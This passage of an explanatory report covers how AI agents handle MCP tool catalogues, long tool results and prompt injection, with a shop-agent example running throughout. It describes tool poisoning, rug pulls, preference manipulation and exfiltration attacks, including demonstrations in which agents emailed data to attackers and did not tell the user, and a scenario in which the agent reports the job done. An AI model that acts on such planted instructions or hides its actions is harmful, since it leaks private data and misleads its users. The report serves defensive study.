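Models can also fail to search at all. Nous Research's *Tool Search*, the documentation for the Hermes agent, describes models that used a tool they could already see instead of searching, or told the user that a capability did not exist. Hermes now gives the model a short list of hidden tools, each name followed by up to 60 characters of description. If the names don't fit in the space allowed, the model sees a one-line summary of each server instead. Nous Research found that agents with this list completed as many tasks as agents with every tool definition loaded.

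### Tokens saved and money saved

Tool search saves more tokens as the catalogue grows. Microsoft measured savings of more than 60% with 50 tools and more than 97% with 1,000. Costs fall less, because repeated tool definitions are usually cached and each search adds another pass through the model.

Partee and colleagues had agents do office tasks with either a fixed list of 100 tools or a search over the same 100. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, search cut input tokens by 17% and cost by 5.5%, though the margin of error on the cost includes zero saving. With Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5, tokens fell by 40% and cost by 22%. In the Claude Code tests, Arcade's system also kept large tool results out of the conversation, so tool search accounts for only part of the savings. Agents completed about as many tasks with search as with the fixed list.

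Codex tasks with one search typically used 28% fewer input tokens than with the fixed list, while those with three searches used 32% more. On short lookups with catalogues of 8 to 37 tools, search increased input tokens by 22%. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list uses fewer input tokens than search when there are fewer than about 25 to 28 tools. The bicycle shop, with 30 tools of about average size, would gain little from search.

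### Why changing the list can cost more

Removing a tool definition that the agent no longer needs may not save the host money. If the definition is near the start of the context, removing it breaks the prompt cache from that point on, so the provider may have to process almost the whole conversation again at full price.

Suppose Dana's agent is working on a long case with 100,000 tokens in its context, and the first 20,000 define tools it has finished with. At the GPT-5.6 Luna prices above, reading the cached context costs 0.2 cents per pass. If the host removes the 20,000 tokens, the next pass costs 1.6 cents, because the other 80,000 are no longer cached. Later passes cost 0.16 cents each, so the agent would need another 35 passes to recover the extra 1.4 cents.

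Hosts can avoid this by adding new definitions after the cached text, as Anthropic's tool search does. They can also route every call through one permanent tool that takes the real tool's name as an input, so the tool list at the start never changes. The MCP documentation advises hosts to disconnect servers between conversations rather than during them.

### Other ways to shorten the list

*Shorter descriptions.* Atlassian built a program that sits between the host and a server and replaces the server's tool definitions with a compact index. The model can fetch any full definition when it needs one. The full definitions of GitHub's 94 tools take 17,600 tokens. The index takes 3,900 at the mildest setting and 500 at the strongest, which hides even the tool names, so the model has to request a list. Atlassian says the program had almost no effect on quality in its own tests, but gives no figures.

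Very short definitions may leave out something the model needs. For instance, an input format may require a date without specifying how to write it. In another of Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the definitions raised accuracy on tools with complicated inputs from 72% to 90%.

The host can keep a list of available servers with a short description of each, and connect to one only when the task calls for it. A skill can also name the servers it depends on, so that the host connects to them when the model loads that skill. Connecting on demand suits general-purpose agents, since nobody knows in advance what users will ask for.

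An administrator can give each agent a fixed list of tools for its task, such as one list for the support agent and another for the accounting agent. The median customer configuration on Arcade starts with 30 tools. Fixed lists work well with caching, and people can review them. However, someone has to keep them up to date, and the agent cannot do anything the administrator did not foresee. Anthropic recommends always loading the three to five most-used tools and making the rest available through search.

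### Descriptions written to win

Loading fewer tool definitions reduces the risk of tool poisoning (instructions hidden in a tool definition) because the model reads less text from server developers. But the developers also write the descriptions that search programs and models use to choose between tools. Anthropic encourages them to write clear, detailed descriptions because these are easier to find. A dishonest developer can write a misleading description to win calls that should go to a competitor. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this *preference manipulation*. Its examples include stuffing a description with common search terms and claiming without evidence that a tool is the fastest or most secure.

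In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well such wording works on a model that is shown all the competing tools. They used eight kinds of server, including weather, web search and cryptocurrency prices. In each test, one manipulated server competed with five others that did the same job, so a model choosing at random would pick it 16.67% of the time. A server's operator would do this for money, since some servers charge for each call and others earn from advertising.

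Blunt praise at the start of the description won every time in almost all settings. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o write subtler descriptions in four advertising styles and revise them to look less suspicious. Averaged over the four styles, these won the following share of choices:

| Model | Manipulated server chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 | 73.8% |
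| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% |

The most effective style imitated expert recommendations. It won at least 95% of the time with every model except GPT-4o. The subtle versions were also hard to detect. Language models acting as reviewers flagged at most 5% of these revised advertisements, compared with 10% of the unaltered descriptions and 37.5% of the bluntly worded ones.

All five models are now old, and each kind of server had only ten test requests. The 16.67% baseline was calculated, not measured. For a given kind of server, GPT-4o often chose the manipulated one every time or never, so its choices may have followed a pattern that had little to do with the advertising. In a further test with a time server, six of eight competitors used manipulative wording, and three of the five models chose an honest one. The models' responses stated a preference for the most straightforward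 tool.

Tool search lets a dishonest developer try to manipulate the search ranking as well as the model's choice, because the model can choose only from the tools that the search returns. Arcade's search ranks only tools on the organisation's approved list, so an unapproved server can't get into the results through clever wording. Approved servers still compete with each other in the ranking. Where several do the same job, an administrator can approve just one, which also gives the model fewer similar names to confuse.

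## How is returned data cut down before the model reads it?

Showing the model fewer tools doesn't shrink the results those tools return. Suppose Dana's supervisor asks the bicycle shop's agent which customers paid twice last month. If the database server returns all 3,000 payments at 40 tokens each, the result is 120,000 tokens, about eleven times as much as everything in Dana's earlier job. It would fit in a 200,000-token window, but nearly all of it would be useless because only a few customers paid twice.

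### Why long results are a problem even when they fit

Much of the cost comes from sending the same text to the model repeatedly. Tech Adventures in Business Central's *Context is a voting chamber* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at $5.00 per million new input tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones. At those prices, the payment list costs at least 60 cents on the first pass and 6 cents on every later pass while it stays in the context. *Omokage* (2026) reports on 840 sessions in which agents wrote code for graphics processors, using models that included Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The models read an average of 20 million input tokens per session, and 98.2% of that was cached text that the agents had sent before. Long contexts are normal in coding work. *KernelFlume* (2026) reports a median of roughly 80,000 tokens for one set of Codex sessions, with some above 200,000.

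A long context also slows the model's output. The hardware keeps the processed form of the context in memory and reloads it for each output token. In measurements for *CoMem* (2026), the time per output token rose steadily with prompt length.

The effect on accuracy is harder to determine. The usual starting point is *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models by Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications. "Context rot" means that a model uses its context less reliably as it grows. Chroma kept each task the same and added irrelevant text. In one test, models answered questions about a user's past chats after reading either the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, or a full history of about 113,000 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version.

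In another test, Chroma hid a sentence in a long text and asked models about it. One question asked for the best writing advice someone had received from a college classmate. Adding a similar sentence about advice from a college professor lowered accuracy, and the drop was larger in longer texts. Tool results contain many items that are easy to confuse in this way, such as two customers with the same surname. Chroma did not establish why long inputs cause trouble, and all 18 models it tested are now old.

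Newer models still lose accuracy on very long inputs. GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow links through a large network. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on it with 256,000 tokens of input and 79.4 with a million, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1, according to Agentpedia, which took the Mythos figures from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Part of the drop may occur because a longer input also contains a bigger network, with more links to follow. Chroma raised this objection to the benchmark in 2025.

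*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents that fetch their own data on 15 office-style tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from emails and course pages, and varied how much data the agent had to read. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of data and 14.7% with 256,000. GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 21.3%. The longest setting exceeded Claude's 200,000-token window, and more data also meant more items to check, so these figures probably overstate the effect of length alone.

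Some agents made basic mistakes. One correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Another fetched the first 100 products in a shop, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes coding agents in long conversations that re-read files and repeated calls that had already failed.

Newer models do well on related tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 77.8% of Toolathlon Verified, a revised version of the benchmark from which Zeng and colleagues adapted their tasks. But that test does not vary the amount of data, so it cannot show how much of the weakness remains.

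Developers have several ways to keep the context short:

| Method | What the model doesn't see, or no longer sees | Who or what decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result limits and paging | Anything beyond the limit, unless the model asks for more | The tool's developer, sometimes the host |
| Programmatic tool calling | Results that a script uses along the way | The script, which the model writes |
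| Filtering web pages | The parts of a page that the code drops | Code that the model writes |
| Clearing old results | Results from earlier calls | A fixed rule in the host |
| Summarising | The full history | The model that writes the summary |
| Sub-agents | Everything a sub-agent read on the way to its answer | The sub-agent, within its assignment |

### Limits on the result

The simplest fix is for the tool to return less. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends paging, filtering, range selection or truncation for any result that could be long. The shop's database tool might return 50 payments at a time, or let the model filter by date and amount. Hosts can also limit the size of results. Claude Code's default limit is 25,000 tokens per result.

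A developer can also let the model choose between a short and a full response. In one of Anthropic's examples, a Slack tool returns the same conversation in 72 tokens in the short form or 206 in the full form. The short form leaves out the identifiers that other calls need, so an agent has to request the full form to fetch the thread's replies.

These limits discard data before anyone knows whether the task needs it, and an agent may mistake the first page for the whole list, as the product-search agent did. Anthropic advises developers to include instructions in any shortened result for how the model can continue, such as by running several narrow searches.

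### Programmatic tool calling

With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script that calls the tools, and only the script's output enters the context. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives the example of an agent that has to find all error logs from the past hour and file a ticket for each distinct error. If the model called the tools directly, thousands of log entries would pass through its context. With a script, the job runs as follows:

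1. The host turns the tool definitions into functions that a script can call. One fetches logs and another creates tickets.
2. The model writes a script of about 200 tokens. It fetches the errors, keeps the first entry for each distinct message, counts how often that message occurs and files a ticket for it.
3. The script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct network access. Whenever the script calls a function, the host intercepts the call, adds the credentials, sends it to the right server and hands the result back to the script.
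4. The script prints one line with the number of tickets and the number of log entries. The model reads that line, which is about 15 tokens long, and none of the logs.

The documentation puts direct calling at more than 100,000 tokens, as an illustration and not a measurement.

The model has to decide what to discard before it has seen any data. The example script treats two errors as the same only if their messages match exactly. If every message included a customer number, the script would file a separate ticket for each customer, and an oddly high count in the summary line might be the only sign of the problem that the model sees. A script that fails halfway may already have filed some tickets, which the model then has to report. If a server doesn't describe the format of its results, the host can have a small model extract the fields, but that model may omit fields or make them up.

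Anthropic measured the savings in internal tests published in November 2025. On complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose a little, from 25.6% to 28.5% on a knowledge retrieval test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a second benchmark.

Zeng and colleagues found larger gains when agents had 128,000 tokens of data to deal with. They ran each method on 75 test cases and measured the share that the agent completed:

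| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Clearing old results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Summarising | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Notes in memory files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

Each test case counts for 1.3 percentage points, so the differences for clearing and summarising amount to one or two cases each and could easily be chance. Programmatic calling raised each model's score by seven to ten cases, and it reduced the text GPT-5.2 processed from 141,000 tokens to 102,000. The implementation also affected the score. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' own version of programmatic calling, and to 49.3% with Anthropic's.

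A script is not worth the trouble for a quick lookup with a short result. It is also a poor fit when the agent needs to read the text itself, as Dana's agent must read the customer's complaint to answer it.

### Filtering web pages with code

This approach suits web pages because most of a page is usually irrelevant to the question. Since February 2026, Anthropic's search tools have let Claude write code that filters pages and search results before they enter the context. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports that filtering raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 45.3% to 61.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 33.3% to 46.6% on BrowseComp, where an agent has to find one obscure fact online. On DeepsearchQA, where an agent has to find every correct answer to a question and is penalised for wrong or missing ones, each model gained 7 to 8 points.

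Input tokens fell by 24% on average across the two benchmarks, but the work did not always become cheaper, because the model has to write the filtering code and output tokens cost more than input tokens (five times as much for Opus 5). Weighted by price, token use fell for Sonnet 4.6 but rose for Opus 4.6. Both models have successors, so a developer would need to measure the trade-off again.

### Clearing and summarising

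Clearing removes old tool results once the context passes a set length. In Zeng and colleagues' version for GPT-5.2, the host deleted half of the accumulated calls and results when the context reached 200,000 tokens. What gets deleted under such a rule doesn't depend on what the agent will need later, so the agent may have to repeat a call. Clearing also breaks the prompt cache, as removing a tool definition does.

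Summarising, often called compaction, replaces the whole history with a summary that the model writes, so the agent can keep working beyond the limit of its window. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a window of about 130,000 tokens. With summaries, it processed almost 1.5 million tokens per task but completed only two more of the 75 cases. Each summary requires an extra request and can drop details that the agent needs later, as *Omokage* points out. According to *SmoothAgent* (2026), existing systems also make the agent wait while they clear or summarise its context.

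A shorter history can make an agent less reliable. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models chains of simple operations, such as updates to several account balances. In one version the model kept the full history, and in another it kept only recent turns and a record of the current state. As the chains grew longer, success fell faster with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that agents fail more because of the number of steps that depend on one another than because of the length of the context.

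The models in that study were old and mostly small, and the shortening removed the agent's own earlier work, which is different from removing 3,000 payment records. I think the two sets of results are mostly consistent, and that a host should remove bulky tool results first and be much more careful with the agent's record of what it has done.

### Sub-agents

A sub-agent is a second agent that handles one part of the job in its own context window. It might read forty web pages and return a single paragraph, and the main agent sees only that paragraph. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes a similar method for a single agent, called Context-Folding. The agent branches off to handle a subtask, then collapses its work there into a short summary.

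Sub-agents have helped recent models with web research. On BrowseComp, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% with sub-agents, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% and 88.5%, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that lists results from the June 2026 system card. The newsletter Natural20 reports that multi-agent set-ups also gave the best scores for any given delay. Several agents can search more pages than one, so the context they save may explain only part of the gain.

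Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, completed 34.0% of Zeng and colleagues' cases by itself, but only 26.7% in a framework that encouraged it to use sub-agents. On some tasks it started many sub-agents without the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself with a context full of useless text. It eventually made up some of the details.

### What a shorter context does for security

A model cannot follow an instruction it never reads. If an attacker planted text in one of those thousands of log lines, the agent filing the tickets would not see it, because the script returns only two numbers. Page limits and filters are less dependable, since the planted text may be in the part they keep. Clearing happens too late to prevent an attack, because by then the model has read the text and may have acted on it.

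Text that the model never sees can still reach other systems. The script in the documentation copies each error message into the title of a ticket, so any text in those messages goes straight from the logging server to the ticket server, where another agent may read it. The Model Context Protocol documentation warns that results from one server are untrusted input to another, and that hosts should review the calls a script makes just as they review direct ones. It also warns that shortening the script's output does not prevent exfiltration (sending private data to a destination the attacker controls). A tool call in the middle of the script could send the data out while the model sees only a harmless summary line.

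Scripts also complicate consent. Dana can read one email draft before she approves it, but a script might create fifty. According to the documentation, approving a script does not approve every call it makes. The host may let a user approve one kind of call for a single run, such as creating tickets, but it must still check each call against that permission. Under the same guidance, hosts should also keep credentials out of the script and check its printed output before the model reads it, since that output can include text written by a stranger.

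Summarizing is risky because a planted instruction can survive in the summary after the original text is gone from the context. As with saved notes, the model may restate the instruction as if it came from the user. The closest evidence is from persistent memory, where Yang and colleagues found that agents saved new copies of planted instructions from their own session records.

A sub-agent's conclusion can pass on an instruction in the same way. If the sub-agent has tools, it could also carry out the instruction before it reports back, so some defences give untrusted text to a quarantined model that has no tools.

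## How can text from a connection act as an instruction?

An email in ticket 4182 can take control of the bicycle shop's agent because the model receives it in the same form as Dana's request. The whole context, from the shop's instructions (the *system prompt*) to the latest tool result, is one sequence of tokens. Markers between the parts label each part's role, such as user or tool. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence, so any part can influence the prediction.

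AI companies train their models to rank these roles. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual order as system prompt, then user, then tool output. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. But the model learns this ranking from examples, and no software enforces it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give more weight to a user's unsafe request than to the system prompt that forbids it.

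Tool definitions can get a higher rank than their authors deserve. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a test of poisoned tool definitions, puts the definitions in the system prompt, where a stranger's description has the same top rank as the shop's own instructions.

### How a model judges who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models represent roles internally. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

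The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning text an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any markers and still 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text, so the style of the text affected the result more than the label did.

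Style also affected what models did. Text that imitated a model's reasoning got models to comply with a forbidden request 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after a rewrite that kept the argument and removed the style. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least role confusion and 70% of the time where it measured the most. The probe needs access to a model's internal activations, so these results don't show how well the newest closed models distinguish between roles.

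### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose the shop's website has a search box for orders, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command can then make the database run it.

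Early work on prompt injection mostly concerned users who attacked the chatbot they were talking to. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never talks to the model. It showed that web page text hidden from human readers could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the chatbot read the page for someone else. The attacks it described included stealing data, falsifying summaries, planting instructions in memory and spreading the injection from one email assistant to the next.

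Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf.

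Strict separation would also make an agent much less useful. Dana's agent has to use the guidance in tool descriptions and error messages, and act on customers' requests for things the shop wants to provide, whereas a database never needs to act on the text in a name field.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training alone can never guarantee the separation. Suppose someone has to tell from a model's internal representation of a piece of text whether its source was trusted or untrusted, and both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

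P = ½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best method of telling them apart would be wrong 1% of the time.

Some overlap is certain at the model's input, because the word "refund" has the same representation in Dana's message as in a customer's email. By later layers, the model has combined each word with its context and could in principle have separated the two uses. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that some overlap remains in those layers, so their argument is weaker than a general impossibility proof. The probe results make the assumption plausible for at least some models. The argument also does not apply to systems in which separate software decides whether to allow a tool call.

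### When each kind of text takes effect

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) write in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that text from a server can influence an agent while the model plans, while it fills in a tool call, and while it works with a result.

The model reads tool descriptions while it plans, so a poisoned description can influence the agent before it calls any tool, and the poisoned tool itself never has to run. In the attacks that Wang and colleagues tested, a legitimate tool always carried out the harmful step, so the log would contain only calls to trusted tools. Some descriptions added a false preliminary step to a common kind of task, such as working with files. Others changed one input of a later call, such as the recipient of an email.

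Wang and colleagues moved attack texts that other researchers had written for tool results into tool descriptions, where they almost never worked. This is probably because the texts were bare commands, while an attack in a description has to apply to a task that the user hasn't set yet. A model's resistance to one kind of attack may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance to the other.

The model uses a tool's input format to fill in a call, and a field's description can include a request for information that the tool doesn't need. The format can also mislead an agent without containing any instruction. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes tools whose default settings combine options dangerously, so an agent that accepts the defaults makes an unsafe call.

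Tool results arrive in the middle of a task and can affect every later step. More people can attack through them than through any other route, because an attacker doesn't need to run a server. The planted text doesn't have to be a command. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), a browser agent summarising customer reviews mistook text inside a review for a button and clicked the wrong part of the page. In the bicycle shop, a customer's email might contain a passage laid out like a note from one of Dana's colleagues.

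Often nothing checks a server's text before it reaches the model. Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of eleven frameworks for building agents and found that all of them pass tool descriptions to the model unchecked. Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven finished applications in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), and five did not check tool definitions before using them. Users may not catch the problem either. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed all the inputs of a call before asking for approval, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones.

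### Changed definitions, neighbouring tools and shared names

Approving a tool gives limited protection because the server can change the tool's definition afterwards. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which introduced the term "tool poisoning", calls this a *rug pull*. The server's operator may have planned the change from the start, or an attacker may have taken over a legitimate server. The protocol can't forbid changes because developers need to fix and improve their tools. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a new tool list with the previous one.

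A poisoned description can also change how the model uses another server's tools. Suppose the shop adds a fourth server whose only tool converts inches to centimetres. The tool's description could include a false rule about how to address outgoing emails. The new server has no contact with the server that sends email, but the model reads both servers' tool definitions and may apply the rule when it sends an email.

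Invariant Labs demonstrated this in the code editor Cursor, using a trusted email server and a malicious server that offered a tool for adding numbers. The agent sent emails to the attacker's address instead of the recipient the user had named, and it didn't tell the user. A host can't safely ban every reference to another server's tools, because an honest developer may need to explain how two tools work together. Approving even a trivial tool therefore gives its developer some influence over how the agent uses all its other tools.

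A malicious server can also give its tool the same name as one the user already trusts, so that calls meant for the trusted tool go to the malicious one. As *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* points out, this requires no instruction text, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording won't catch it. Whether this works depends on the host. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, while Claude Code uses prefixes to tell them apart. Legitimate servers often share tool names too, so a shared name is only weak evidence of an attack.

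### What turns a followed instruction into harm

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. The Model Context Protocol encourages users to combine tools from different sources, which can easily give an agent all three.

The shop's agent would meet all three if one of its email tools could send messages as well as save drafts. An attack would then go as follows:

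1. A stranger writes to the support address, and the ticket server stores the message, including a passage meant for the agent.
2. Dana asks the agent to deal with the ticket. The `get_ticket` call brings the passage into the context, which is the exposure to untrusted content.
3. If the model follows the passage, it calls `list_payments` for other customers. The database server receives a valid request with the shop's credentials and can't tell that a stranger prompted it. This is the access to private data.
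4. The model emails the records to the stranger, using the tool that sends messages.
5. The model tells Dana that it has dealt with the ticket.

If the agent can only write drafts, Dana has a chance to notice the strange recipient before anything leaves the shop. But it is difficult to block every route by which data can get out. Willison points out that a web request, an image loaded from an outside address or a link that a user clicks can all carry data to an attacker.

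A malicious server can meet two of the conditions by itself. Its tool descriptions are untrusted content, and its operator receives whatever the agent enters into its tools. In another demonstration by Invariant Labs, the agent read the user's private files and passed their contents as an extra input to a tool for adding numbers. An agent connected to such a server can therefore leak data even if it never reads an email or a web page.

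Other kinds of harm don't require all three conditions. If a customer's email leads the agent to issue an undeserved refund, the shop loses money even though no private data leaves it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a broader test, in which an attacker needs a *source* (a way to influence the agent) and a *sink* (an ability that is dangerous in the wrong context). The refund tool or any tool that deletes records would be a sink.

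### Will agents always fall for injections?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that agents would remain vulnerable even if models could separate instructions from data. (Abdelnabi also co-wrote the 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection.) They draw on *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what condition it may pass, such as consent. They apply the same questions to an agent's actions, and their argument has four steps:

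1. Whether an action is appropriate can depend on facts outside the text. If an email says that the department head has approved a travel refund, what matters is whether that is true.
2. A useful agent has to act on some outside claims. If it ignored all of them, it would also ignore real approvals.
3. The agent can't verify every claim before it has to decide, and an attacker can write anything that an honest sender might write.
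4. Some pairs of situations will therefore look identical to the agent, although acting is right in one and carries out an attack in the other.

If an attack and an honest request look the same to the agent, it acts on each with the same probability, *p*. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An agent that always decides the same way gets one of the two situations wrong every time.

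The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether such pairs exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem does not prove they exist in every deployment, and that better verification can remove the ambiguity. For example, if a customer claims a double charge, Dana's agent can check the payment records. If a customer claims that someone promised a free helmet by phone, there may be no record to check. The agent could still ask Dana, but it would then be working less independently.

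The theorem also doesn't establish how common these cases are or how much damage they allow. A customer's email would almost never be a good reason to send out everyone else's payment records, so the shop can forbid that outright and lose very little. The argument is much stronger for small, plausible requests such as the one about the helmet, which human staff find difficult too.

The paper's main experiment used an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. An attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote emails meant to make the assistant reply anyway, and revised them after each failure. When the assistant ran on the same model, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% before this process. Most often, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread.

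The experiment supports the theorem less than it seems to. It is better evidence that models confuse who is speaking, as Ye and colleagues found, than that this confusion is unavoidable. The user's real request was in the context and did not allow sending, so a model that reliably tracked the source of each message could have refused. The assistant's instructions also told it not to ask the user before sending, which removed the most obvious check.

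Two further tests, which involved no attacker, suggest that clearer limits help. In one, a user let a colleague make certain requests, and the colleague then made a request that the user hadn't allowed. Three models complied in 30% to 36% of cases when there were no earlier requests, and in 7% to 25% after some legitimate ones. In the other, one email combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one to contact an outsider. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of cases, but never when the user had said that external messages needed approval. For GPT-5.2, the same statement reduced the rate from 65% to 12%.

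### The case for accepting some risk

OpenAI also doubts that anyone will completely solve prompt injection. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser, the company compares the problem to online scams, which persist although people have learned to limit the damage. It argues that training models against newly discovered attacks, combined with safeguards outside the model, can keep reducing the risk.

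In its 2026 post, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the worker's employer limits how much one worker can give away. According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. If the model is fooled, separate software looks for private information that is about to go to a third party, and asks the user or blocks the transfer.

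Models differ greatly in their resistance to prompt injection. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same attacks on 18 models, success rates ranged from 0.4% to 49.7%, although the attacks did not adapt to each model. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that existing defences only partly reduce the risk.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines security in a way that fits this approach. An agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing that the attacker couldn't already learn from the agent's ordinary work. A customer who tricks the shop's agent into disclosing her own payments has gained nothing if the agent would have told her anyway, but the agent has failed if she obtains someone else's. By this standard, an agent can follow an injected instruction and still keep its data safe, but the shop would need other limits to prevent wrongful refunds.

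The comparison with human staff has weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison shifts responsibility for a technical flaw from OpenAI to users. Attackers can also reuse a successful trick more easily on models than on people. In the experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, the best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked unchanged on three other models in 63% to 93% of cases. Willison considers stopping 95% of attacks a failure by web security standards, since attackers can keep trying until something works. David C advises against using a language model in a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

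Whether the risk is acceptable therefore depends largely on what an agent can do once an attacker has fooled it. The shop requires a supervisor to approve refunds above €200. If that rule exists only as a note in the agent's memory, a persuasive email might override it. If the payment software enforces the rule, a deceived agent can lose at most €200 on each refund, and a daily limit would cap the total.

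## How often do injection attacks succeed in tests?

Published success rates for injection attacks range from 0% to more than 90%, and Claude Opus 5 has results at both ends of that range. Most of the variation comes from differences between the tests, so a rate means little unless you know how the researchers measured it.

### How a test works

Researchers give an agent tools and a harmless task, and put an attack somewhere an outsider could write, such as a tool definition or the body of an email. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

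Researchers can count an attack as successful at different points. Suppose someone emails the bicycle shop with instructions meant to make the agent send other customers' payment records to a stranger.

1. *Intended call.* The model writes a call that would email the records. Some tests stop here and never run a tool.
2. *Executed call.* The host passes the call on, and the email server runs it.
3. *Data that arrived.* The records reach the stranger's mailbox.

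An attack can fail between these points. The host may ask Dana for approval, or the model may send the email but leave out the records. A test that counts intended calls therefore gives the highest success rate for the same behaviour. Some researchers instead check the test environment afterwards, for example to see whether a file has changed.

A good test also measures whether the agent still completes the user's task, because an agent that can't use its tools at all would never leak anything and would get a perfect security score.

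### The early benchmarks

AgentDojo (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, is one of the best-known early benchmarks. It places attacks in tool results and runs the agent for several turns in a simulated environment that changes as the agent acts. InjecAgent, also from 2024, has 1,054 single-turn test cases. Both are now mainly of historical interest. According to Anthropic, Claude models had reached the top of most public benchmarks by July 2026, so scores on them now show little difference between models.

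Wang and colleagues built MCPTox to test poisoned tool definitions, which the earlier benchmarks didn't cover. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned definition. An attack succeeds if the model writes a call that uses a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose, so MCPTox measures attempted calls. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

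The models hardly ever recognised these attacks. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues didn't count these as successes because the attack was meant to work only through trusted tools, so the 36.5% success rate leaves out some cases in which the attacker influenced the agent.

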